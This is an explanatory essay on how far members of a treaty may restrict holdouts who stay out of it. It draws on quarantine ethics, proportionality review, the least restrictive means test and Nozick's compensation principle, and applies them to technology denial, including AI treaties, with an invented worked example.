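# Restricting Holdouts: Quarantine Ethics and the Least Restrictive Means Test

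## Who a holdout is, and how a restriction on one is reviewed

When people or states adopt common rules for a dangerous technology, there is usually a holdout, meaning a person, community or state that declines to join. Lawyers call a state that stays out of a treaty a non-party. The holdout may already have the technology or be able to build it, and the members may want to limit what it can have, buy or learn from them. This raises the question of how narrow those limits must be. Public-health officials have long faced much the same problem with people who might carry a disease, and ethicists and courts have developed fairly exact tests for it.

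Writers on AI treaties face this problem too. If some states agree to limits on the most capable AI systems and others do not, the members have to decide what to withhold from the rest. The obvious candidates, such as advanced chips, have ordinary uses as well as dangerous ones, so a ban wide enough to stop a dangerous system may also take computing away from hospitals and universities that endanger nobody.

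### What a holdout refuses

Refusal can mean at least four things, and a holdout may refuse one without the others.

- **Membership.** The holdout will not sign the treaty or take a seat in the body that runs it.
- **Rule by others.** It will not accept outside inspectors, judges or majority votes, though it might put the same limits into its own law.
- **Contact.** It wants no trade, visitors or exchange of ideas with the members.
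- **Limits on the hazard itself.** It means to keep the pathogen, the enrichment plant or the data centre running as before.

A holdout endangers outsiders directly only when it refuses limits on the hazard. A state can stay out of a treaty out of pride or principle and still observe every limit in it, in which case the members have little ground for restricting it. A community that wants no contact is in one way an easy case, because a trade ban deprives it of little it wanted.

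A holdout that refuses rule by others is harder to deal with, because if no outsider may look inside, the members cannot tell whether it keeps the limits or quietly breaks them. They have to act on suspicion. Public health uses the word "quarantine" for restrictions imposed on suspicion, and "isolation" for those imposed on confirmed cases.

### Quarantine, isolation and the closed district

*The Ethics of Quarantine* (Upshur, 2003) distinguishes quarantine from isolation by symptoms. Quarantine separates people who have had contact with a disease but are not yet ill, usually for the known incubation period, to see whether they develop it. Isolation separates people who already have symptoms from others. A third measure, the *cordon sanitaire*, limits movement into and out of an area where the disease exists, whether or not a given resident is infected. A cordon is therefore over-inclusive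 almost by design, meaning it burdens people who pose no danger.

Isolation is the easiest of these to defend. Rothstein notes in *From SARS to Ebola* that it usually involves fewer people, and that the sick are generally willing to accept it because they want treatment. Quarantine restricts people who feel well and may never fall ill, and officials tend to overuse it when they understand a disease poorly. The word comes from the Italian for forty days, which is how long ships had to anchor off Venice before unloading, although plague incubates in ten days at most. During the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a lung disease unknown until then, authorities quarantined several hundred thousand people. Relatively few of them developed the disease, and local health officials later conceded that the response had been out of proportion to the threat.

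Quarantine and isolation, when applied to states, both mean cutting off trade or contact. The best-known example is the American naval quarantine of Cuba in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missile sites there. Kennedy (1962), in *Radio and Television Report to the American People*, announced "a strict quarantine on all offensive military equipment" under shipment to Cuba. He added that the United States was not, for the time being, denying Cubans the necessities of life, as the Soviet Union had tried to do in its 1948 blockade of Berlin.

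The order he signed the next day, *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (Kennedy, 1962), prohibited surface-to-surface missiles, bomber aircraft, bombs, air-to-surface rockets, guided missiles, warheads and the equipment to support or operate them. The navy could stop and search any ship heading for the island. Wherever possible, it was to let a ship with prohibited cargo sail to another destination of its own choice, and to seize the ship only if the crew refused. Except in self-defence, the navy could use force only after it had tried to communicate and the ship had failed to comply, and then only as far as necessary. Other cargo went through, and the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko (1962), recorded in a telegram to an unidentified recipient that the tanker *Bucharest* had passed the zone "without hindrance".

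Unlike a disease quarantine, which keeps a hazard in, the quarantine of Cuba kept a hazard out. Such a measure is now called technology denial, which means withholding specified goods or knowledge from a target while other trade and contact continue. The word "quarantine" also served a diplomatic purpose. According to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, the operation had been called a "limited sea blockade" until the announcement, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that a blockade was legally an act of war. The historian Colman writes that American officials went on to argue that the quarantine fell short of a traditional wartime blockade. The list of goods and the rules for using force made the measure narrow, but the Secretary of Defense could add further classes of equipment to the list, and Kennedy had said that he would extend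 the quarantine to other cargo if needed.

### The four steps of proportionality review

Judges mostly use proportionality review to decide whether a government has restricted someone too much. The procedure began in Germany. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) found that by the end of the 1990s virtually every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted its main tenets, with the partial exception of the United States. The review starts once a claimant has made an initial case that a measure infringes a right, and the judge then takes four steps.

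1. **Legitimacy.** The aim must be one that the government may pursue.
2. **Suitability.** The measure must actually serve that aim.
3. **Necessity.** No lighter measure would serve the aim as well. Lawyers also call this step the test of the least restrictive means: among equally effective measures, the government may use only the one that burdens people least.
4. **Balancing.** The protection gained must outweigh the burden imposed.

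The order matters because a measure that fails any step fails altogether, so a judge need not weigh the benefits of a ban that does not work or is more restrictive than necessary. A measure that passes the necessity step can still fail at balancing, since even the least restrictive measure that works may do more harm than it prevents. Not every court takes all four steps. The courts of the European Union and the European Convention on Human Rights, and the judges of the World Trade Organization, normally begin with suitability. American judges apply a least-restrictive-means test in their strictest form of review, but Stone Sweet and Mathews note that in some cases the balancing may never happen.

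The wording of the necessity step also varies. British courts took the test from a 1986 Canadian judgment, *R v Oakes*. Under Lord Reed's version, given in the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), a court considers whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising" the objective, so an alternative can count even if it works slightly less well. The majority's version, printed in another UK Human Rights Blog post (2013), lacks that qualification. How to measure restrictiveness is also disputed.

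Both versions come from a case about a restriction meant to slow Iran's nuclear programme. In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered everyone in the country's financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with that programme. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court set the order aside by five votes to four. The majority accepted the order's aim, but reasoned that the risk came with banking in general and that comparable banks, which posed the same risk, were still free to trade. They found that singling out one bank was arbitrary and out of proportion to anything the order could achieve. In their view the order was under-inclusive, meaning that it left out others who posed the same danger. The four dissenters thought that the Treasury deserved more latitude and had good reasons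 for not including every Iranian bank.

A narrow restriction can fail too. It may affect only one target yet do almost nothing for its stated purpose, in which case it burdens that target without making anyone safer.

Bank Mellat could sue, but a state under a trade restriction may have no court to go to. In that case, the four steps serve mainly as questions for the people who draft the restriction.

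### Two lists from public-health ethics

Public health ethicists have asked similar questions. *Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) sets five conditions for a policy that overrides a value such as liberty or privacy. The policy must be likely to protect public health (effectiveness), and its benefits must outweigh what it infringes (proportionality). There must be no less troubling way to reach the goal (necessity), and officials must keep the infringement as small as they can (least infringement). They must also explain the policy to the people it affects (public justification).

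Upshur has four principles, which he wrote for measures that limit a person's freedom of action:

- **Harm.** Without the measure, there would be clear and measurable harm to others.
- **Least restrictive means.** Officials try voluntary quarantine before they turn to orders, bracelets or locked rooms.
- **Reciprocity.** A society that asks people to give up liberty for others owes them food, shelter and support, and must see that they suffer no penalty for complying.
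- **Transparency.** Officials give their reasons clearly and allow an appeal.

The lists line up with the courts' four steps roughly as follows.

| Step of review | Childress and colleagues | Upshur |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | taken for granted: the aim is public health | harm |
| Suitability | effectiveness | no separate principle |
| Necessity | necessity, least infringement | least restrictive means |
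| Balancing | proportionality | partly in least restrictive means |
| Outside the four steps | public justification | reciprocity, transparency |

Lawyers use "proportionality" to mean the whole review, Childress and colleagues use it for the balancing alone, and Upshur uses it as another name for least restrictive means. From here on, "proportionality review" means all four steps.

Two of the five conditions, necessity and least infringement, share a row and may well be one condition. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that they are logically equivalent, because if no equally effective policy infringes less, then the policy already infringes as little as it can. They reject the reply that necessity picks the kind of measure, such as a tax instead of a ban, while least infringement sets its degree. A tax of a million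 per cent on sugary drinks is in effect a ban, they answer, so kind and degree cannot be separated. This seems right, though it is still useful to remind an official who has shown that she must detain someone that she also has to say for how long.

A disagreement of more practical importance is over what officials must show before using force. Childress and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever proposes force, but in many contexts they require only a good-faith belief, supported by reasons, that milder measures would not work. Officials need not try those measures first. Upshur's 2002 article, as quoted by the NCCHPP, a Canadian public-health centre, in *Principles for the Justification of Public Health Intervention* (2016), allows more coercive methods "only when less coercive methods have failed". Waiting for a milder measure to fail is an unattractive rule when a single failure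 could cause irreversible harm. However, Upshur is more lenient about evidence that a measure works. He worries that requiring such evidence would paralyse officials early in an epidemic, and he would have them err on the side of public safety.

The four steps do not include openness or reciprocity, though courts do have a requirement similar to openness. In the Bank Mellat case, a six-to-three majority also ruled against the Treasury because it had given the bank no notice and no chance to reply before the order took effect. Reciprocity has no such counterpart, but it can change the result of the review, because supporting the restricted person lowers the burden on them and may persuade them to consent, making force unnecessary.

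*COVID-19 and the ethics of quarantine* (Spitale, 2020) gives the example of Eyam, an English village where plague broke out in 1665. The parish priest persuaded the villagers to close the village themselves, and told the Earl of Devonshire that they would stay if they had supplies. Neighbours left food and medicine at a well. By the end of the epidemic, 257 of roughly 700 villagers had died, and some researchers suspect that the confinement helped the disease spread among them. The villagers bore a very large burden for other people's safety and seem to have received little in return.

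### An exposed person who will not stay at home

Suppose a woman has nursed her brother, who turns out to have a disease like SARS. She feels well. The health department asks her to stay home for ten days, the incubation period, and she refuses because her employer will not pay her for that time.

The restriction aims to keep the holdout from infecting others, which is a legitimate aim if the disease passes from person to person. Upshur would immediately rule out quarantine for anthrax, which does not. Keeping her at home serves the aim while she might still become infectious, but no longer does so on the eleventh day.

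The necessity step is harder. Her objection is about money, so the department can offer to replace her wages. If she still refuses, it might ask for a daily temperature check instead, provided that people with this disease do not infect others before they feel ill. The next steps are a legal order to stay at home, a guard at the door and a locked ward. Experience suggests that officials seldom need the stricter measures. In Toronto in 2003, about 30,000 people went into quarantine, and the city's health department reported only 22 orders for mandatory detention. These figures suggest that most people comply, but they are weak evidence of what this woman will do, because she has already refused.

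Whether the department needs to restrict the holdout depends largely on how it described its aim. Rothstein points out that a quarantine can leak and still work, because an epidemic shrinks once new infections fall below the number of people who recover or die. The department can therefore probably accept one refusal and leave her alone if its aim is to end the epidemic, but not if its aim is to protect the passengers on her morning bus. With a hazard that a single leak is enough to release, there would be no room for even one refusal.

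The next step is to weigh the burden on her against the risk to others. The burden is ten days of her life, which is easier to ask for if someone pays her wages. The risk depends on the chance that she is infected, the number of people she would meet and how ill they would become. If the disease is grave enough, that risk can justify force. Spitale cites the World Health Organization's position that limiting the rights of patients with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis who wilfully refuse treatment may be necessary to protect the public, as a last resort. For a bad cold, the department should let her go to work, even if a locked door is the only thing that would keep her in and so passes the necessity step.

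## What counts as the least restrictive means

As Allen and Selgelid point out, the necessity condition compares only measures that are equally effective. When the more restrictive of two measures also does more good, the condition does not settle which to choose.

They illustrate this with an education campaign that brings 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1, and a quarantine that brings 20 units at a cost of 10. The campaign's much better ratio does not make it the least restrictive means, because the quarantine does twice as much good. The condition therefore cannot settle which to use. Someone still has to decide, by balancing, whether another 10 units of benefit are worth another 9 units of cost.

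Savulescu (2020), in *Good reasons to vaccinate*, takes a similar view when discussing compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. He calls the test "a very weak principle" because liberty only breaks ties between options of equal expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Officials more often have to weigh liberty against utility, and Savulescu argues that any extra coercion must then be proportionate to the gain in expected utility over the next best option.

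A test that rules out only restrictions that do nothing for the goal is weak, but it can still be useful. Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, wonders why anyone who had agreed on a goal would choose a more restrictive measure than they needed. Venetian officials did so when they kept ships at anchor for forty days. Officials may be ignorant, rushed or hostile to the people they confine, and even a weak test will rule out some of the needless restrictions they impose as a result.

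Another objection, which the bioethicists Wilson and Dawson raised in a dispute over bans on trans fats, is that the four steps count liberty twice, at necessity and again at balancing. Allen and Selgelid reply that a measure simply passes or fails each condition, so including liberty in two conditions doesn't give it extra weight. Similarly, a plant needs enough water but not so much that it drowns, and having both requirements doesn't give water too much weight.

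### An invented example

Suppose a holdout state runs a technology with a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster abroad. Its neighbours have agreed on common limits and are considering three measures. They could let the state keep buying the technology if it admits inspectors, which would cut the risk by 90% and impose a burden of 2. They could deny it the technology, which would also cut the risk by 90% but impose a burden of 5. Or they could stop all trade, which would cut the risk by 95% and impose a burden of 40. These numbers are invented, and the burdens are measured per year in the same units as the harm.

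The last two columns add the burden to the expected harm, which is the remaining risk multiplied by the size of the disaster.

| Measure | Yearly risk left | Burden | Total cost, harm of 1,000 | Total cost, harm of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Inspection with continued access | 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 1,002 |
| Denial of the technology | 0.1% | 5 | 6 | 1,005 |
| Full embargo | 0.05% | 40 | 40.5 | 540 |

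The necessity step removes denial, since inspection does the same job at a lower burden. It cannot remove the embargo, although the embargo is twenty times as burdensome as inspection, because no other measure on the list cuts the risk by 95%. Only balancing can do that. Savulescu's rule, put into numbers, becomes:

*A heavier measure is justified if (extra risk removed) × (size of the harm) is greater than the extra burden.*

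Compared with inspection, the embargo reduces the risk of disaster by 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005, for an extra burden of 38 units. That burden is justified only if the disaster would do more than 76,000 units of harm. At 1,000 units, the embargo would reduce expected harm by only half a unit, so the neighbours should stay with inspection, but at 1,000,000 units the reduction would be 500 and the embargo would be the better choice.

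The answer therefore depends heavily on a number that people will dispute. An advocate of the embargo could make almost any burden pass the test by proposing a disaster as large as human extinction. People may also disagree about what the number should measure. Savulescu notes that it is an ethical question whether to count deaths, years of life or well-being, and whether to include lost liberty at all.

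The necessity step also depends on precise numbers. It ruled out denial only because denial and inspection cut the risk by exactly the same amount. If denial cut the risk by 91%, it would pass, and with a harm of 1,000,000 that one extra point would be worth 100 units against an extra burden of 3. Nobody could measure such a small difference before a disaster. Allen and Selgelid list among the condition's limits that it gives no guidance when people do not know whether the alternatives are equally effective.

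Looser wording helps a little. Kass, whose framework Allen and Selgelid compare with others, asks officials to take the less burdensome option "assuming benefits are not significantly reduced". One percentage point is presumably not significant, so denial would fail the test again. The embargo is harder to judge, because its advantage over inspection can be described as only 5% of the original risk or as half of the risk that inspection leaves.

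Dawson raises a different problem. Under the test, officials must choose the least restrictive means to a fixed aim, so those who want a heavier measure can make it "necessary" by changing the aim. Inspection is enough if the neighbours aim to cut the risk by at least 90%, but if they aim to bring it down to 0.05%, only the embargo on their list is enough. That is a good reason to settle and defend the aim before anyone lists the measures.

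The list of options may also be too short, because the neighbours could both send inspectors and withhold the technology. If the two measures work independently, denial stops 90% of what inspection misses, which leaves a yearly risk of 0.01% at a burden of 7. This combination is safer and less burdensome than the embargo, so the embargo fails at the necessity step, however large the disaster would be. Even if denial stopped only half of what inspection missed, the combination would be as safe as the embargo.

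That result is fragile, though. A state that can hide a plant from inspectors can perhaps also smuggle in its parts, so both measures would fail together and the second would add little. A holdout that admitted inspectors in exchange for access might also turn them away once the access ended, unless the neighbours offered something else.

Allen and Selgelid say that the condition can mislead in combinations of this kind. Read strictly, it permits only the single least infringing measure, even where two together would do more good. In their example, quarantine slows the spread of an epidemic while extra medicine helps those already ill. They propose applying the condition only among measures that share the same narrow subgoal. Inspection is meant to detect misuse and denial is meant to slow construction, so on this reading inspection would not make denial redundant. However, a drafter can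 easily give each restriction its own subgoal so that every one passes, which brings back Dawson's problem.

### Counting options or ranking freedoms

So far we have taken the burden of each measure as given. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, distinguishes two ways to assess it. The quantitative way is to count the options people lose. If one order keeps an infected man from his workplace, and another keeps him from his workplace and his friends, the second is more restrictive. The qualitative way is to ask which freedoms people lose and how much those freedoms matter. Byskov quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who found it odd to say that a person choosing among three terrible options is as free as one choosing among three excellent ones.

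Byskov's main example of the quantitative way is the "intervention ladder" from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007), a British report on public-health policy. The higher the rung, the stronger the justification a government needs. The table runs from the bottom rung to the top. The middle column gives the Council's examples, and the right-hand column adds possible counterparts for a holdout state, which the Council did not propose.

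| Rung | Public-health example | Counterpart for a holdout state |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or monitor | disease surveillance | satellite observation |
| Provide information | campaigns to encourage walking | sharing evidence of the hazard |
| Enable choice | free fruit in schools | free safety equipment |
| Change the default | salad served unless the diner asks for chips | equipment sold with its safety limits switched on |
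| Incentives | tax breaks on bicycles | cheap fuel for states that accept limits |
| Disincentives | taxes on cigarettes | tariffs |
| Restrict choice | removing unhealthy ingredients from food | technology denial |
| Eliminate choice | compulsory isolation | full embargo |

Byskov has three objections to the ladder when people read it as a count of lost options:

- **It leaves out other values.** Doing nothing in an epidemic is the least restrictive policy and an irresponsible one. Byskov concedes that a defender can answer this by comparing measures only when all else is equal.
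- **It treats help as interference.** A subsidy for vaccination sits several rungs up, yet it gives people who could not afford the vaccine a choice that they lacked.
- **It treats all freedoms alike.** Being able to care for one's children matters more than being able to choose between two equally good washing liquids.

The order of the ladder's rungs is also doubtful. Dawson asks why a cycle lane, which takes nothing away from anyone, should rank as more restrictive than a leaflet. Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, attribute this problem to an assumption that people are most autonomous when the state leaves them alone. They propose a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can increase autonomy as well as reduce it.

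These objections seem sound, though one of Byskov's examples goes too far. He supposes that people who count options would choose awareness campaigns over a ban on sugary drinks to fight obesity, even if the campaigns worked less well. But the necessity step compares only measures that work equally well, so it doesn't require choosing the less effective campaigns.

The two ways of measuring can give different results when the thing withheld is a general-purpose technology, such as advanced computing. The loss is enormous if we count options, because it includes every present use of the technology and every use that somebody would have invented later, so a burden of 5 for denial may be far too low. Byskov's qualitative measure depends largely on what people can still do without the technology. His short list of basic freedoms that no public-health measure may violate covers what people need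 to survive and live decently, such as health care, food and housing. Under his measure, the burden may be modest if hospitals can manage with older machines. But a ban on one small reactor that makes isotopes for cancer treatment could be severe, even though it removes only one option from the count.

Under the qualitative measure, the members could also lighten a denial by exempting hospitals, or by treating the holdout's patients abroad while withholding the machines. Someone who counts options would see little improvement in either, since the holdout would still lose nearly all the same uses. That is a weakness of counting, but counting doesn't depend on a list of valued freedoms. Nobody knows what a general-purpose technology will be needed for in twenty years, and a list drawn up today will probably leave some of those uses out. Byskov himself accepts that the number of options matters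 too.

It also matters who decides which freedoms are valuable. Byskov allows that the value of a freedom varies from person to person. Isolation, for example, is harder on a disabled woman who depends on her family's care than on someone who can look after herself. A holdout that refuses rule by others may likewise find inspectors harder to bear than the loss of the technology. In the invented example, inspection would then be the heavier burden, and the necessity step would rule it out and keep denial. Since the two measures protect the neighbours equally well, the neighbours could let the holdout choose. Kennedy's order on Cuba similarly let ships with prohibited cargo pick another destination.

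Restrictiveness could also be measured by coercion or risk of harm, rather than by options or freedoms. *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics* equates it with coercion, which grows with the penalty for refusing, however little the act itself demands. A heavy fine for not taking fluoride pills is very coercive, though taking the pills is easy. By this measure, an undemanding inspection becomes highly restrictive if the neighbours threaten a full embargo to get it. *Vaccination ethics* mentions the possibility of ranking policies by the risk of harm they impose. An embargo that interrupts the supply of medicine would then count as restrictive because people may die as a result, whatever its effect on their liberty.

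### The dispute over the burden of proof

The burden of proof matters when officials cannot tell whether a lighter measure would work as well. In *Justifying the More Restrictive Alternative*, Johnson and Matlock (2022) accept an initial presumption in favour of the least restrictive policy. They imagine that a gene for antibiotic resistance began on intensive farms and that bacteria carrying it now kill hospital patients. One policy restricts the relevant antibiotics in hospitals only. The other also bans them on farms, fines farmers who keep using them and taxes farmers' use of other antibiotics.

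Johnson and Matlock argue that the wider policy is the one that must be justified, since it restricts more people. They think it can be justified if it is significantly more effective and its burdens fall more accurately on those responsible for the problem. Both claims need evidence, for instance about how often resistant bacteria pass from farms to patients, and Johnson and Matlock concede that much of this evidence does not yet exist.

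Fumagalli (2024), in *Antimicrobial Resistance, One Health Interventions and the Least Restrictive Alternative Principle*, rejects both the presumption and the claim that wider policies are usually more restrictive. He argues that this claim assumes we add up the restrictions on everybody. On that measure, requiring all passengers to wear masks on public transport might be more restrictive than forcibly isolating a few infected people, even though isolation is plainly the harsher policy. Fumagalli would therefore judge a policy by what it does to the person it restricts most.

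He is right about the masks, but his measure counts only the worst-off person, so isolating ten thousand people is no more restrictive than isolating one. That cannot be right for a policy such as a *cordon sanitaire* or an embargo, where a large part of the objection is the number of harmless people it restricts. It seems better to consider both how severely a policy restricts people and how many people it restricts.

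Fumagalli offers two readings of the presumption in favour of the least restrictive policy and objects to both. It may mean that supporters of a more restrictive policy need stronger evidence than their opponents, as a prosecutor does in a criminal trial. Criminal courts require this because punishing an innocent person is normally worse than letting a guilty one go. Fumagalli sees no comparable reason to think that protecting liberty is always more important than protecting people from infection. Or the presumption may mean only that restrictiveness is one consideration among several. But then there is an equally good presumption in favour of the most effective policy, and calling it a presumption is misleading.

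Other critics reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Koplin and Selgelid (2015), in *Burden of proof in bioethics*, argue that decision-makers bear the burden of proof and must choose the policy supported by the best reasons. Allen and Selgelid point out that delay also harms people, so those who want to wait for better evidence should have to justify the benefits lost in the meantime. They add that anyone who claims a milder measure would work equally well should offer some evidence. They suggest replacing pass-or-fail conditions with a scale of acceptability, which would let officials account for how confident they are.

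In the invented example, suppose the neighbours do not know whether inspection cuts the risk by 90% or only 80%. If they stay with inspection until someone settles the question, and the true figure is 80%, the mistake adds 1 unit of expected harm a year for a disaster of 1,000 units and 1,000 units a year for a disaster of 1,000,000. If they begin with the embargo instead, the holdout bears an extra burden of 38 units a year while the doubt lasts. A fixed presumption in favour of the lighter measure is therefore sensible for the small disaster but not for the large one.

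The critics therefore seem right that supporters of a restriction should not always have to meet a higher standard of evidence. It is still reasonable to ask the members to give their reasons first, since they design the measure and the holdout had no say in it. But the holdout knows its own facilities best. If it claims that inspection would be enough, it can support that claim most convincingly by letting the inspectors in.

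## Why people who never joined may be restricted, and what they are owed

The necessity and balancing steps limit how far a restriction may go, but they assume that the members may restrict the holdout at all. The holdout can fairly object that it never agreed to their rules. One reply is that the members may restrict it anyway if they compensate it. Another is that they are acting in self-defense, which doesn't require the attacker's consent.

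### Nozick's independents

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, tried to show that a state could arise without violating the rights of people who never agreed to it. Anarchists had argued that this was impossible, because a state has to stop people from using rival courts and police. Nozick accepts their starting point, a world without government in which people have rights and may enforce those rights themselves. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, divides the story that follows into three stages:

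1. Private agencies form and sell protection to clients.
2. One agency, or an alliance of agencies, comes to dominate each area.
3. The dominant agency stops outsiders from using risky methods of enforcement against its clients, and compensates them by offering its own services, at a reduced price if need be.

Nozick calls the outsiders "independents". Suppose one of them believes that a client stole her horse, and she decides whether he is guilty by reading tea leaves. Varden (2009) notes in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist* that Nozick thought this obviously worse than weighing evidence. She may be right about this client, but her method will also convict innocent people, so the agency forbids her to punish him on that basis. The ban covers only her dealings with clients, so the agency does not intervene in her quarrels with other independents.

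Because of the ban, the agency's clients can now rob her without fearing punishment. Nozick therefore adds the principle of compensation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes. Anyone who forbids people to do "actions that only might harm others", in order to make those others secure, must compensate the people forbidden for the disadvantages the ban causes them. The agency will usually do this by protecting her against its own clients.

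The words "only might harm" matter, because the agency does not owe compensation to everyone it stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three cases:

- **Outlaws.** Some outsiders mean to violate rights, or are reckless or negligent enough to pose a substantial risk of it. The agency may simply stop them.
- **Safe independents.** Others use methods that are about as reliable as the agency's own. The agency has no ground for interfering with them.
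- **Moderately risky independents.** The agency may forbid their methods, but only if it compensates those whom the ban disadvantages.

Nozick does not say exactly where the boundaries lie. He considers a fixed limit on expected harm, above which an action would violate someone's rights, but he also sees that small risks add up. Acts that are each too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause fear may be frightening together, yet banning them all would be needlessly strict. People allow railways because they are valuable, even though a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. Without a government, nobody has the authority to decide which risky activities are valuable enough to keep. States have the same problem with laboratories that each carry a small chance of a serious accident.

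### How much the independents receive

The amount of compensation depends on what counts as a loss. In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield finds three measures in Nozick. To illustrate them, suppose the members ban a holdout's reactor. The holdout loses electricity worth 7 and national pride that it values at 3, and the members would have paid up to 40 to have the reactor closed.

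- **Compensation for disadvantage** is 7 if we count only the electricity.
- **Full compensation** is 10, which is just enough to leave the holdout as content as before.
- **Market compensation** is whatever the two sides would have agreed on, somewhere between 10 and 40.

On Handfield's reading, market compensation is due only when the people imposing the ban gain from having the other party around to trade with. Members who would be happier if the reactor had never existed owe compensation for disadvantage, but they owe nothing to a holdout that builds a reactor just to be paid to close it.

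Varden takes Nozick to require full compensation. Handfield takes him to require compensation only for disadvantages, which seems the better reading because the principle mentions nothing else. This reading also fits Nozick's view that the agency's services are normally enough compensation. As Handfield points out, an independent who loves hunting down wrongdoers loses a thrill that no court can replace, and Nozick would not compensate her for it. But Nozick admits that he has no theory of disadvantage, so a holdout could still argue that its pride should count.

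### Varden's dilemma

Varden argues that compensation is either unnecessary or unable to repair the wrong, depending on whom the agency restricts. If the agency forbids only unreliable methods, it owes no compensation, because nobody has a right to punish people by unreliable methods. If it forbids all independents from punishing its clients, it takes that right away from careful independents because others are careless. In return, it offers them the use of its own procedures, which it already wanted them to use, and it decides by those procedures whether its own client is guilty.

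Nozick rejected the charge that compensation is superfluous. He thought it "too short" to say that one either has a right to forbid something or has none, because one may have a right to forbid it only on condition of paying compensation. This sounds less like an evasion given that some people who use risky methods may be unable to afford better ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If the agency takes away a poor woman's only protection to protect its clients, she seems to have a claim on them even if she never had a right to punish people by reading tea leaves.

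Varden is harder to answer in the case of the careful independent. She has not endangered anyone, and paying her does not explain why the agency may restrict her. The members of a treaty would wrong a careful holdout in the same way if they denied a technology to every non-party because one of them ran its plants badly. They can avoid this by judging each holdout separately and exempting those that keep the limits. The necessity step would probably require these exemptions, since they make the ban less restrictive and need not make it less effective.

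Varden proposes to rescue Nozick's argument by denying that people have a natural right to enforce their own rights. Reasonable people disagree about how much proof of guilt is enough, so anyone who enforces her own view subjects others to her arbitrary choice. Only a public authority that acts for everyone can avoid this. Varden concludes that establishing such an authority wrongs nobody, and that it is wrong to choose to stay outside it.

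This would remove the need for the holdout's consent, but it does little to help treaty members. A body that acts only for its members is still like Nozick's agency, which represents its clients and also judges their disputes with outsiders. The members could use Varden's argument only if their body also represented the holdout, for instance by giving the holdout a vote on the limits.

### Warren's objections

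Warren, arguing from the anarchist side, thinks that Nozick goes wrong as soon as he lets the agency act on risk. Nozick allows it to forbid methods just because it knows too little about them. Warren sympathises with the economist Murray Rothbard, who warned that if fear of a risky activity can justify force, it can justify any tyranny. He contrasts an armed robber trying to enter a house with a group of known robbers meeting for pizza. Both raise the chance of a robbery, but only the armed robber has begun to attack anyone.

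The best reply Warren can find for Nozick is that all self-defence relies on probabilities, since the robber's gun may be unloaded. Warren answers that such doubt does not remove the difference between starting an attack and making one more likely.

Warren's distinction works well for a missile aimed at a neighbour but poorly for accidents. A badly run laboratory is not attacking anyone, even if it is likely to leak, but its neighbours cannot reasonably be expected to wait for the leak. His complaint about missing information is stronger. If ignorance were enough to justify force, the members could restrict any state they knew little about. A fairer rule would require members to show some evidence of danger first, and would let them count a holdout's secrecy against it only after it has refused a reasonable request for inspection.

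Warren also objects to letting compensation replace consent. Many libertarians see a right as a boundary that others may cross only with consent. Warren describes a slightly looser view that allows exceptions when consent is impossible to obtain, when a moral catastrophe is imminent, or when crossing one boundary prevents the crossing of another. Nozick needs a further exception for compensated risk, and Warren sees no principled way to keep it as narrow as Nozick wants.

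The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the same problem in legal terms. A *property rule* requires others to get the owner's consent before overriding a right, while a *liability rule* only requires them to pay the owner. Nozick relies on liability rules when he answers the anarchist, but returns to property rules later in the book when he argues against redistribution, so he does seem inconsistent. This matters less to someone who never thought rights were so strict. Even the looser view Warren describes might allow the members to act against a holdout about to cause a catastrophe.

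Compensation also raises practical difficulties. Warren doubts anyone can work out a just price for something its owner will not sell. Nozick seems to think the agency has done enough if it makes a fair offer, even if the independent refuses. If independents get protection at a discount, clients have a reason to leave the agency and become independents. A treaty could lose members in the same way if it paid only the states outside it. The obvious remedy is to offer the same help to members that give up the technology.

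### Restriction as self-defence

*Contagious Disease and Self-Defence* (Wilkinson, 2007) defends compulsion on grounds that do not depend on payment. Wilkinson starts with a familiar example in which five patients will die without transplants and a healthy man's organs would save them all. Almost everyone agrees that doctors may not kill him, so doing more good than harm is not enough to justify overriding somebody's rights. But if the same man tried to kill someone, the victim, or a third party defending the victim, could use deadly force if necessary. In Wilkinson's view, the state acts as that third party when it confines a person who would infect others.

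Self-defence has limits that resemble the last two steps of proportionality review. The defender must use the least force that will work, which explains why officials must choose the least restrictive means. Wilkinson adds that a defender need only accept a limited burden to avoid using force. Someone under threat does not have to flee to Australia under a new name, and a state may likewise reject a slightly less restrictive measure that is far more burdensome. The members of a treaty should therefore expect to bear some burden to avoid harsher restrictions on a holdout, but they may choose denial over inspection if inspection would be too burdensome.

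Force must also be proportionate to the threat. Wilkinson mentions a German case about defending apples. A person may kill to save her life but not her apples, and for the same reason officials may not quarantine people to stop colds. But when the threat is serious, a defender may harm the attacker more than the attacker would have harmed her. Wilkinson infers that compulsion is proportionate whenever it averts at least as much harm as it causes, though the case for it weakens as the threatened harm becomes less likely. The balancing step is stricter because it requires the gain to outweigh the burden. The members would be wise to use the stricter standard, because they are judging a danger to themselves.

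### Blameless carriers and innocent bystanders

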